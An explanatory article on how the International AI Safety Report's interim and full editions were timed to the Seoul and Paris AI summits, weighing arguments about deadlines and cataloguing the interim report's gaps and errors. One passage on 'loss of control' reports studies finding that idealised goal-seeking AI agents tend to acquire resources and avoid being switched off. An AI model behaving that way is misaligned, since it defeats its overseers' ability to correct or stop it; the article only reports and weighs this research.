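# The International AI Safety Report and the Seoul and Paris Summit Deadlines

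## What the report is and how its dates were tied to the summits

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the published research on general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and which techniques reduce those risks. About thirty governments support it and nominate experts to advise on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government has provided most of the staff. An interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, the full report on 29 January 2025 and a second report in February 2026, each shortly before an international summit on AI.

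Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, started the summit series by convening the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Every country represented, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier AI", the hosts' term for the most capable models. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the participants wanted a follow-up every six months. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with an online session for leaders and a meeting in Seoul for technology ministers. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, CSIS interpreted the new name as a turn away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards the adoption of AI.

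### A deadline in the commission

Sunak proposed the report a week before the Bletchley summit, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, and named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the example to follow. The IPCC is a United Nations body whose scientists assess published climate research for governments and do no new research. The AI report is also a scientific review with government backing, but its chair alone settles the wording, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

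The countries at Bletchley agreed to the plan, and on the summit's second day Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that Bengio would chair the first report. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The UK government commissioned the report in a short document of the same date, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The government promised Bengio a team of academics, an advisory panel and a secretariat, and limited the job to summarising existing research, with no policy recommendations. It also set the deadline: "The Report will be published ahead of the next AI Safety Summit."

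That sentence sets the deadline at the Korean summit without naming a month. In his speech, Sunak said only that the Korean and French summits would be held in 2024. But as the Bletchley summit closed, he also promised a new summit every six months, according to the Reuters report *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (Coulter, 2024). That schedule pointed to about May 2024 for the Korean summit. The deadline was therefore part of the work from the time Bengio took it on.

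Taken literally, the sentence also meant that the whole report would be ready for the Seoul summit. Within three months, the government abandoned that plan by splitting the first report into an interim version and a final one.

The project changed its name three times. At Bletchley it was the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024 the British government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The May 2024 interim report was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the full report keeps as a subtitle under the present name, *International AI Safety Report*. The names overlapped. The British press release of February 2024 already had "International AI Safety Report" in its headline, a year before that became the title, and Bengio (2024) still used the February name in the foreword to the interim report.

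### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February, sets out the project's principles and procedures. It gives the chair final authority over the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The chair appoints a writing group to draft the text. Sixteen people wrote the interim report, with Daniel Privitera as lead writer. All sixteen stayed on for the full report, and thirteen more joined them. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works, was scientific lead on both.

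The chair also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The interim report had 26, and the full report had 32. The new advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the European Union and the United Nations. The panel had 32 members for the interim report and 33 for the full report, after the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added one. Under the rules, the panel meets at least twice while each report is being written, comments on drafts and sees a near-final version, but it has no veto. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

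The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, hosts the secretariat, and Mila has contributed staff. (The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed.) The rules require the secretariat to see that the report arrives "to a high quality and on time". They therefore made British officials responsible for the schedule but gave the chair control of the text, so officials had no formal power to cut a disputed paragraph to meet a deadline.

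### Two quarters and two summits

The UK government's rules called for two iterations of the first report, one in the second quarter of 2024 and another, building on it, in the fourth. The passage setting out this schedule does not mention a summit. Elsewhere in the rules, the summits affect only the panel, whose members come from the countries at Bletchley and whose membership comes up for review after each summit.

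The UK government's press release from the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, described the timing differently. According to the release, the initial findings were due before the Korean summit in the spring, and the second publication was to coincide with the talks in France. In his statement for the release, Bengio referred to summits in Korea and France "later this year".

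At first, the rules and the press release did not conflict. With a summit every six months, the meetings after November 2023 would fall in May and November 2024, within the second and fourth quarters named in the rules. The officials who wrote the rules probably had the summits in mind and chose quarters because neither host had announced a date, though no document confirms this. The difference in wording began to matter only when France moved its summit out of 2024. The fourth quarter and the French summit were then separate deadlines, and the report could either meet the fourth-quarter deadline and appear well before the summit, or skip that deadline and wait for the summit.

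### How late 2024 became January 2025

Coulter's Reuters report of 29 April 2024 mentioned in passing that the French government was postponing the next summit to 2025, but gave no reason. Within weeks, around the time of the Seoul summit, an article in Fast Company Middle East gave the date as February 2025. Governments were less specific in public. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders looked forward to the French summit without dating it, and Asia Business Daily reported that the Korean minister who closed the Seoul meeting spoke only of "next year".

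Soon after the Seoul summit, Bengio wrote in a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that he would present the report's final version in France "next February". The date was common knowledge among people who followed the summits by 24 July, when Pouget (2024) gave it as February 2025 without comment in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. *AI Action Summit* (Council of the EU, 2024), a French note to other EU governments dated 26 November, gives the exact days. France had thus settled on February by about the time of the Seoul summit, but none of these sources gives the day it decided.

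The report's own date changed more slowly than the summit's. On 17 May 2024, eighteen days after the Reuters story, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the final report as "expected by the end of 2024" and due in time for the French summit. A December report would meet both deadlines, since the summit was in February. The British government therefore still planned to finish within the year, although the summit was already moving into 2025. The writers nearly met that plan, stopping work on 5 December 2024, within the fourth quarter. The report was published on 29 January 2025, 29 days after the quarter ended.

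There is no known official explanation for those 29 days. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that the team was publishing ahead of the Paris summit, but did not explain the timing further. The UK government's web page for the full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), lists the publication date and the presentation in Paris but not the earlier target.

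The simpler of two explanations that fit what is known is that publication was timed to the summit. The government had promised since February 2024 that the second version would coincide with the summit in France, and a report published just before Christmas would have been seven weeks old when the leaders met.

The other possible explanation is that the work took longer. In May 2024 the government said the final version would also include evidence from industry and civil society, and it did. The interim report acknowledges five British organisations and a few individuals, while the full report lists 19 reviewers from civil society and 14 from industry. Review on that scale takes time, but it would explain a late cut-off date better than the long wait afterwards, which pushed publication into the new year. The summit is therefore the more likely cause, but this is an inference from the dates,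 and both may well have contributed.

### The timeline

| Date | Event | Days since the commission | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Britain commissions the report at Bletchley Park | 0 | |
| 1 February 2024 | Britain names the panel and publishes the rules | 91 | 91 days from the commission |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | 197 | 106 days from the naming of the panel |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul summit opens | 201 | 4 days from the interim report |
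| 5 December 2024 | Cut-off date for the full report | 399 | 202 days from the interim report |
| 29 January 2025 | Full report | 454 | 55 days from the cut-off date |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris summit opens | 466 | 12 days from the full report |

The first drafting period, from the commission to the interim report, lasted 197 days. The second, from the interim report to the cut-off date, lasted 202 days, only five days longer. Counting both periods, the team had 399 days to prepare the full report, about twice as long as it had for the interim report.

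The team could do more in the second period than in the first, although the two were equally long. The first period's 197 days had to cover everything from recruiting writers to final layout, and there was no panel for the first 91. That left 106 days for the panel to comment on the scope, the writers to produce a full draft, the panel to read it and the writers to respond. Bengio credited the writers and senior advisers with commitment "over the past few months", which is probably a fair measure of how long the drafting took. The second period began with a finished text, a working secretariat and sixteen writers who had already been through the process once. It ended at the cut-off date, which left the team another 55 days before publication.

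The move into 2025 probably also gave the writers a little more time. If Britain had published on 31 December 2024 and still needed 55 days between cut-off and publication, the writers would have had to stop on 6 November, about four weeks earlier than they did. But if the 55 days were mostly a wait for the Paris summit, the postponement may have added no writing time and only made the text older when it came out. The chair used the gap to add a short note on test results that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model after writing stopped, but the chapters describe the field as it stood on 5 December.

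## Three views on publishing a scientific report for a summit

People involved with the report have disagreed about whether the summit dates were good for it. The British government thought they were, because ministers would have the findings when they met. Bengio agreed in February 2024, but three months later he attributed gaps in the interim report to a lack of time. Researchers who study international institutions have emphasized who runs the report and who hosts the summit more than the dates. These groups rarely responded to each other, and hardly anyone has written specifically about the deadline, so some steps in the arguments below can't be attributed to a named source.

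### The case that the date helped

The argument runs as follows:

1. A team with a fixed public deadline delivers, while a team without one keeps revising.
2. Ministers and officials read a long scientific report when they are about to meet on its subject, and seldom otherwise.
3. A summit gives the report a place on an agenda, where governments have to respond to it or at least acknowledge it.
4. So a report that appears just before a summit gets finished, finds readers and has a better chance of affecting what governments agree.

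The UK government said in a February 2024 press release that it expected the report to inform the coming summits and policymaking more widely. In the same release, Bengio called it an important tool for the discussions in Korea and France. In a UK government statement issued with the interim report in May, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, predicted that it would play a "substantial role" in Seoul. The government made much the same prediction about Paris in January 2025. techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, expected the report to give policymakers a single source of information to act on. Most of them were launching the report at the time, and none explained why timing it for a summit would have this effect.

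*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an explanation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, released this policy memo a week before the Paris summit. Bengio is one of its thirty authors, as is Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The memo described the summits as a "forcing function", meaning a fixed event that makes people finish what they would otherwise put off. In its clearest example, AI companies promised in Seoul to present risk-management frameworks in Paris, which made the next summit their deadline. The memo also included the scientific report among the achievements it credited to the series' format and regular schedule.

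They did not apply the idea to scientists writing a report, so the premise about delivery extends their argument. The premise is plausible, because the team met both of its summit deadlines but missed the target of finishing in 2024, which was no longer tied to a summit once France had moved its date. However, if Britain held the text back for the summit, as seems likely, the delay is evidence that officials believed the premise about readers rather than evidence about delivery.

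One objection to the premise about readers is that few ministers can have read the interim report in the four days before the Seoul summit, since it has more than eighty pages of text before its glossary and references. A defender can reply that ministers rely on officials, and that the governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel had already seen a near-final draft. This reply supports a more modest claim, that the date gave officials a reason to write a briefing on the report that week.

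Velasco and colleagues recommended a smaller meeting between annual summits, where a core group of countries would discuss an interim "State of the Science" report and prepare for the next summit. This proposal suggests that they did not think publishing a report before a summit was enough to secure a proper discussion. The practice of releasing a scientific report shortly before a meeting has spread nonetheless. In 2026 the United Nations introduced the preliminary report of its own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, just before an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva.

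### The case that the date limited the report

Here the premises are about what writers do when they run out of time:

1. Searching the literature, drafting, collecting comments and revising take a certain amount of time, and extra staff can shorten it only so far.
2. When a fixed date leaves less time than that, the writers save it by covering fewer subjects and consulting fewer people.
3. They also have to stop writing some weeks before the event, to leave room for review, layout and the launch, while the field keeps moving.
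4. So a report written for a summit is narrower, draws on fewer contributors and is older on arrival than one that its authors publish when it is ready.

The main person who holds this view is the chair, Yoshua Bengio. The interim report's introduction attributes its focus on general-purpose AI to the "limited timeframe". The report leaves out "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as screening job applicants, but acknowledges that it can do serious harm. In a note at the end, Bengio also blamed the lack of time for other gaps in coverage and for some hurried decisions about procedure.

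This admission deserves some weight because it comes from the person with final authority over the text, who had good reason to present the result as complete. But lack of time is an easy explanation for any author to give, since it accounts for a gap without questioning anyone's judgement. The introduction gives a second reason for focusing on general-purpose AI, which is that it was advancing fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. That would have been a good reason to choose the same scope even with two years to write.

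Outside critics who blame the summit date are hard to find. The nearest are Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin group held in July 2024. They found four limitations in the interim report and the process behind it:

- It covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, and so left out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend content online.
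- It dealt with risks, although many governments care as much or more about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone had set the procedures.
- The writers used published sources and had no means of taking in classified or company data, or of hearing from the public.

Pouget and colleagues did not attribute any of the four limitations to the Seoul deadline. They called the narrow scope intentional and regarded such limitations as inevitable compromises in so new and urgent a project. They mentioned the limited time only to praise what the team had managed. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the advisory panel, was the only member whose objections appear in the interim report. He found the tone too negative and wanted future versions to cover human rights assessments and the effects of generative AI on society, but he did not mention time.

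Velasco and colleagues provide some outside support for the premise about working time. They liked regular summits but thought that holding them every six months strained the organisers, and they warned that without enough preparation the meetings could become repetitive. They recommended one summit a year. They were discussing the summits themselves, but a team writing for those summits had the same six months.

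No named critic has argued that the summit calendar made the text out of date. Pouget and colleagues argued more broadly that even a report confined to advanced AI would be hard to keep up to date, because important research often appears outside peer-reviewed journals and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. That problem exists on any schedule, and a summit makes it worse only if the team stops writing earlier, or publishes later, than it otherwise would. Whether the Paris summit made the full report more out of date therefore depends on how much of the time between the cut-off date and publication went on production and how much on waiting for the summit.

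In the same paper, Pouget and colleagues warn that if an independent report had to wait for the results of UN negotiations, it could come out late, and its authors could be pressured to bring their findings into line. A summit date poses less of a risk, since nobody has to agree on anything before the report can appear. But hosts can move a summit, as France did, and the report's schedule may then move too.

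### The case that the institution and the host mattered more

The third argument starts from what makes governments use a scientific assessment:

1. Governments rely on an assessment when they consider it legitimate, which depends on who took part and who controlled the text.
2. A report without a permanent home, budget or mandate has to secure its future after each edition, and no organisation has the lasting job of promoting its findings.
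3. The host of a summit chooses the subjects. If it has other interests, the report will be marginal there however well timed it is.
4. So moving publication by a few months changes little, while a different institution or a different host can change a great deal.

This conclusion is an inference from what these researchers chose to analyse. Nobody has stated it in quite those words, and several of the researchers also value a regular schedule.

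Pouget and colleagues argue that governments accept an assessment more readily when many of them have helped produce it, but that each additional participant slows the work. They also argue that a wider range of topics attracts more countries but makes the result less coherent. They concluded that no single body could satisfy all these demands and proposed two reports. The United Nations would produce a slow one, on benefits as well as risks, which governments would help to write. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year and confine it to the risks of advanced AI. The annual report would build on Bengio's but have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

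Pouget and colleagues care so much about control of the text because of their comparison with older scientific bodies. Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's 195 member governments a stake in its findings, but critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. On the UN committee that studies radiation, governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this lighter arrangement would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable, whereas AI changes quickly and involves large economic and security interests. The arrangement for Bengio's report is closer to the radiation committee's. If they are right, winning governments over was always likely to take longer than writing the report, regardless of when it was published.

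They then rated three possible hosts for the annual report. "Robustness" here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

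The paper calls these ratings initial indications. None of the candidates is good on every count. The OECD, for example, has long experience of annual expert reports, but its members are mostly wealthy countries and do not include China. When the UK government launched the full report in January 2025, it said that it would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a suitable long-term international home.

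One of the paper's examples counts against the argument. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, was a single report commissioned by the British government. It had no formal link to the United Nations, but according to Pouget and colleagues, UN bodies used it in their work because of its quality and relevance. A report can succeed without a permanent institution to support it, though climate policy in 2006 already had institutions ready to use such a report, and AI policy in 2024 had very few.

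The premise about hosts has more direct support. Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. They warned that a host could neglect important work already under way, and that later hosts might know less about AI safety than the first ones did. Around the time of the Seoul summit, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the result as a turn to "boosterism". In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) judged that, after the Delhi summit, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat were still limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy.

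Bommasani (2025), one of the report's writers, argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that gathering and summarising evidence is a separate task from getting scientists to agree on what it means. He considered Bengio's report the best summary available and thought it should remain a summary. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the task of reaching agreement, because he thought the summits were too political and did not put researchers at the centre. He contrasted Kamala Harris, who as US vice president in 2023 spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, with her successor J. D. Vance, who told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to discuss opportunity instead.

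Bommasani still wanted the summits to continue. His objection is about where scientists should settle their disagreements, and someone who accepts it can still think a summit is a good place to present a finished summary. He therefore supports the premise that politics governs what happens at a summit, but not the conclusion that the date is unimportant.

More recent work on an "IPCC for AI" has also focused on design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) made recommendations on the mandate and working arrangements of the panel that the United Nations was then planning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from an expert workshop, identifies an obstacle that the climate comparison can hide: AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. An assessment body would have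 to resist that pressure while keeping the broad participation that gives it legitimacy, which the paper treats as at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

Much of this research comes from people close to the report. Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, who worked in the secretariat, co-wrote both Oxford memos. Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write the interim report, contributed to the first memo and to the Carnegie paper. They know the process well, but their praise for the report is not independent.

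### Questions that separate the views

Most people could accept some of each argument. A deadline can speed up a report's delivery and also force it to leave out a chapter, and a host can then ignore the result. Supporters of the three views disagree about which effect was large, so they expect different answers to five questions.

| Question | If the date helped | If the date limited the report | If the institution and the host mattered more |
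|---|---|---|---|
| Did lack of time remove content? | Little that ministers needed; the essentials were there in May 2024 | Yes, and the missing subjects return in the full report, once the writers have had more time | Some, but the largest gaps remain in later editions |
| Was the text out of date at launch? | Slightly, but not in ways that would mislead a minister | Yes, on points that matter for policy, and the wait for the summit made it worse | Perhaps, but this made little difference to how governments used it |
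| Did the limits come from the mandate? | Largely, so the deadline is not to blame for them | Only a few did, such as the lack of policy recommendations | Largely, because Britain and the other governments decided what to ask for and whom to involve |
| Did the summits bring attention and use? | Yes, both, in Seoul and in Paris | Attention, but less use, because governments could point to what was missing or old | It depended on the host: more use in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, than in Paris |
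| Does another schedule do better? | No; without a summit, reports slip or find fewer readers | Yes; more time or more frequent updates produce a broader or fresher text | Not by itself; a new date changes little without a new home or a different agenda |

Several of these are harder to settle than they look. If the full report covers more than the interim report, the reason could be the extra time, but the team had also grown and consulted more widely. A better test is whether the full report expands on the subjects that Bengio said were missing or too brief in the interim report for lack of time.

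The mandate question mainly concerns scope. The report makes no policy recommendations because the commission ruled them out, and extra time would not have changed that. Why it excludes narrow AI is disputed. The introduction to the interim report attributes the exclusion to the deadline, while Pouget and colleagues called it intentional. Both may be right, if the government asked for a report on the most capable systems and the deadline then discouraged the writers from going further.

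Whether the report was out of date depends less on the length of time between its cut-off date and publication than on what happened in that time. A result that would have changed one of the report's conclusions matters much more than a new model that confirms a trend it already describes, even if the result appears only a week after the cut-off date.

A report can get attention without being used, so each needs its own evidence. Newspapers may cover a report because a summit is about to open, and governments may welcome it in a declaration without changing any policy. A commitment that follows from a particular finding would be better evidence of use, as would an official citing the report to explain a decision. The comparison between Seoul and Paris is also imperfect, because governments had an interim report at Seoul and the full report at Paris, and the American administration changed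 in between.

The question of schedules has the fewest cases to compare. All three reports preceded summits, so comparing them cannot show what happens without a summit. The main exceptions are the two Key Updates, short supplements that Bengio's team published between editions, in October and November 2025. They were also shorter than the main reports, so if they were more current or attracted less notice, their length could be the reason.

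## What the Seoul deadline left out of the interim report

Bengio said that lack of time left gaps in the interim report. The text does have gaps, as well as mistakes that suggest a rushed finish, but it gives other reasons for several of the gaps and no reason for some.

### How the team wrote it

According to the interim report, seventy-five experts contributed to it, most of them as advisers. Sixteen writers drafted it, all of whom had posts at universities, research institutes or other organisations.

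Bengio recalled in his foreword that the panel commented first on the scope and later on a full draft. Both rounds took place within fifteen weeks of the government naming the panel. The comments still had some effect. Yi Zeng, the Chinese member, said in the UK government's press release that the writers had incorporated Zeng's major suggestions "at different levels".

Later editions had more time. The planning phase alone for the second report ran from February to July 2025, according to the contributor list in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is nearly as long as the interim team had for all of its work, including recruitment.

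Bengio has written little about the final weeks of work on the interim report, but the text contains some evidence of what happened. The report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as an example of general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind announced it on 8 May 2024, so at least one edit dates from the last nine days before publication. According to the caption under one borrowed chart, the team had asked the author for permission to use it. In the caption under another, the team thanks the owner for giving permission, so the first request was probably still open when the report was published.

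There are also plain mistakes:

- A sentence about cyber defence competitions breaks off where the name of the example should be.
- In the section on auditing, a pointer to a figure about audits leads to a chart of computing power.
- In a passage on AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, the cross-references are mixed up. Readers who want to know about accidents end up in the section on malicious use.
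- The writers cite the same reference for a claim about chip factories and for a claim about sign language.

None of these errors affects a finding, and any document of this length has some. But a careful proofreader would normally catch them, which suggests that nobody had time for a full final check.

### What the writers blamed on time

| Limit | Reason given in the interim report |
|---|---|
| No coverage of narrow AI in its own right | Limited time; general-purpose AI was also advancing faster and its risks were less understood |
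| Short treatment of the AI divide and the environment | Limited time |
| Too little judgement of how strong individual studies are | Limited time |
| No input from companies | Conflicts of interest |
| Input from very few civil society groups | None specific to it |
| No full assessment of open-source models | None |
| No assessment of chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Too little scientific work |
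| No coverage of autonomous weapons | Other forums deal with them |

The restriction to general-purpose AI is the largest gap that the interim report attributes to lack of time, and the one for which that explanation is weakest. The UK government had already confined the report to frontier AI, a "narrowly defined scope", when it commissioned the work in November 2023, before time could have run short. The same document set the deadline, so officials may have narrowed the scope to meet it, but the reason they gave was that a report on frontier AI would complement the work of the United Nations, the OECD and other bodies.

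In his note at the end of the interim report, Bengio called the restriction the right decision and promised only to define more precisely which kinds of AI were in scope. The full report kept the same focus, as Britain's technology department, DSIT, told a parliamentary committee. That the restriction remained after eight more months suggests that lack of time was not the main reason for it.

The restriction also left out less than the introduction suggests, because the interim report uses evidence about narrow AI where needed. Its section on bias draws on studies of facial recognition, of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and of algorithms that allocate healthcare. The report does not discuss narrow AI, such as the software that drives cars, as a subject in its own right.

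Bengio's two examples of subjects cut short are more convincing. One is the "AI divide", the gap between the countries that develop and profit from AI and those that do not. The section on it in Bengio's report is less than two pages long and mostly about who builds AI. It describes where the leading researchers work, who buys the best chips, and how technology companies outsource data labelling to poorly paid workers in low-income countries. Bengio's stated concern was that people around the world do not share equally in the benefits. The section has only a few sentences on obstacles to this, such as power cuts and poor internet access, and does not estimate how many people they affect.

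The evidence is thin in places too. The writers cite a second-hand estimate that OpenAI was spending $700,000 a day to run its models in April 2023. They use it once to illustrate the growth in computing and again, in almost the same words, to show what poorer countries and universities cannot afford. By May 2024 the figure was a year old. After publication, one of the sixteen writers also stressed the need for broader global inclusion (Okolo, 2024, *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*).

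The other example is the environment, which gets little more than a page. The interim report estimates that the largest AI training runs of 2023 each used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It projects that if that figure tripled every year, the largest single run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all American data centres consumed in 2022.

The interim report did not say how likely such growth was, although it had explained earlier that a shortage of electricity might prevent it. A 960-megawatt data centre could power a training run about a hundred times larger than GPT-4's, but continuing at the same pace for more than a few years would take more power. The report needed to connect these two passages, but apparently no one did so.

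The environment section is also among the least polished. One sentence contradicts itself on renewable energy because the word "although" is missing. Another has a stray "not" that reverses the definition of emissions from making hardware. Bengio singled out this section as too short, and the cluster of errors in it supports his account.

Citing the lack of time, he also promised that the next report would draw on more research and would sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. The shortfall in research was modest, since the interim report already cited more than 860 works, but its failure to be explicit enough about the strength of some studies was a real weakness.

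### Gaps with another reason, or none

Bengio deliberately excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although he acknowledged that they were behind most of the recent advances and did their own research on risk. Companies could not comment on the text or submit evidence. But the exclusion was incomplete. Japan's nominee to the panel was Hiroaki Kitano, whom the UK government introduced as Sony's chief technology officer, and the report relied on what AI companies had published about their own models.

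In the same note, Bengio invited them to submit evidence for the full report. Their conflict of interest would still exist eight months later, so he must have thought he could manage it, for example by taking written submissions and leaving the writers to judge them. Because such arrangements take time to set up, the deadline may have contributed to the exclusion, although he did not say so.

It is less clear whether the deadline limited input from civil society. Bengio wrote that the team had taken input from only a "very limited set" of organisations, but gave no specific reason. The secretariat thanked five British organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat. There is no obvious reason in principle for an international report to favour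 British groups. Officials in London most likely asked the people they already knew because they were short of time.

The interim report calls a model open-source if its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. The report says twice that it does not fully assess the advantages and disadvantages of releasing models this way, and does not explain why. It does cover the main considerations in one long paragraph. No one can recall a model once it is public, even if it turns out to be dangerous, but many more people can look for its faults and repair them. The added risk of misuse depends on what people could already do with closed models or a search engine.

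The paragraph lacks a conclusion, perhaps because the writers were short of time or because they were cautious. Whether to restrict open models was a heated policy question in 2024, and the rules barred the writers from recommending policy.

The interim report gives reasons unrelated to the deadline for leaving out weapons. It excludes chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on the grounds that there was too little scientific work to assess. That is probably fair for nuclear weapons but less obviously so for chemical ones, since the same section cites research in which an AI tool generated plausible new toxic molecules. The report leaves autonomous weapons to other international forums.

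Bronwyn Fox, the Australian panel member, wanted later editions to include the experience of First Nations peoples. Like Seoighe, the Irish member, Fox did not blame the deadline.

### Listing views without weighing them

"Loss of control" refers to scenarios in which society can no longer constrain an AI system, even when it is clearly doing harm. The section on it in Bengio's report opens by summarizing three views. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, some consider them likely, and some consider them unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Over the next three pages, the report calls the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times and says twice that expert opinion cannot replace research. It does not say how many experts hold each view or which view has the better evidence.

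The middle of the same section, however, does weigh some evidence. Several mathematical studies have found that an idealised AI agent with a goal would tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. The interim report pointed out that most of these studies assume a goal chosen at random, whereas real developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. It judged the support from more realistic settings to be weak so far. A minister could use this kind of assessment, but neither the section's summary nor the executive summary included it.

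The discussion of future progress has a similar problem. The interim report says that different experts support the possibility that AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, which rules out very little. It explains the dispute well enough. One camp expects that "scaling", or training models with ever more computing power and data, will lead to systems with broadly human abilities. The other thinks that today's methods lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect. The report notes that the two views are not necessarily incompatible, but it doesn't say what results over the next year or two would favour one or the other.

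The interim report also cites a study that does not support its claim about wages. It suggests in the section on jobs that wages could grow much faster than in the past if AI complements human work, and that recent surveys of the use of general-purpose AI support this view. Its example is a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven OECD countries, in which about 80% of the workers who used AI said that it had improved their performance. That finding is about performance rather than pay, and the OECD ran the survey in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so few of those workers can have been using general-purpose AI.

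The section on scams reports a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" by email in early 2023 and links it to ChatGPT. The text does not mention that the figure comes from Darktrace, which sells email security. Being more explicit about the strength of individual studies, as Bengio promised, would have dealt with both cases.

One defense of the interim report is that the disagreement was real and the report was meant to record it. The UK government's rules required the team to acknowledge where and why experts disagreed and to present the debate objectively. In his blog post, Bengio argued that clarifying the disagreements should motivate more research. In 2024 there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control, so any figure the chair announced would have been made up. At least some readers saw the report this way. Buckley (2024), in *DSIT releases the interim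 International Scientific Report*, a summary for techUK's members, described it as an overview of current understanding and attributed its lack of firm conclusions to the lack of consensus.

The reply is right about the big questions, but it does not cover the wage survey or the email figures, where nobody was recording a disagreement. Under the rules, the writers also had to evaluate the evidence and explain why experts disagreed, not just list their positions.

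Some sections meet that standard. The interim report cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but it also cites a later analysis that placed the model much lower under other conditions, and describes what happened to lawyers who trusted it. On biological weapons, the report explains that only a few studies had tested whether AI helps an attacker more than the internet does, that their results were mixed, and that their methods were immature. These sections had the same deadline as the rest, so the difference in quality probably owes something to who drafted each section and how much good research was available. More time for revision would have most improved the sections with weak first drafts.

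### How much the admissions prove

Bengio's note is good evidence that the deadline left parts of the text less developed, because the sections on the subjects he named are as short and unfinished as he implied.

The evidence that the deadline removed an entire subject is much weaker. The interim report identifies only narrow AI as a candidate, and the terms of its commission had excluded that subject before work began.

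The deadline therefore probably limited the report's assessment of the evidence more than its coverage of risks. An official preparing for Seoul could find most of the major risks of general-purpose AI in the interim report, but would often have had to work out alone how far to trust the evidence for each. Earlier drafts or the panel's comments would show whether the writers cut anything to meet the deadline, but of these the interim report includes only Seoighe's objections.

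## What the full report added, and what it missed after December 2024

At the end of the interim report, Bengio listed the improvements he wanted in the next edition. He wrote the list before the second round of work began, so it is a fair test of the full report. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report, up from 75, and most of the newcomers were writers. The full report is also longer, with its conclusion on page 214 rather than page 83.

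| Promise in May 2024 | What the full report has | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on more research | More than 930 works cited by the opening of its last main part, against about 860 in the whole interim report | Yes |
| Hear from companies and civil society | Reviewers from 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations | Yes |
| Say more about the environment | Eleven pages instead of little more than one | Yes |
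| Say more about the AI divide | Four pages instead of fewer than two, mostly about research | In part |
| Be more explicit about how compelling studies are | Clear warnings in some places, none in others | In part |
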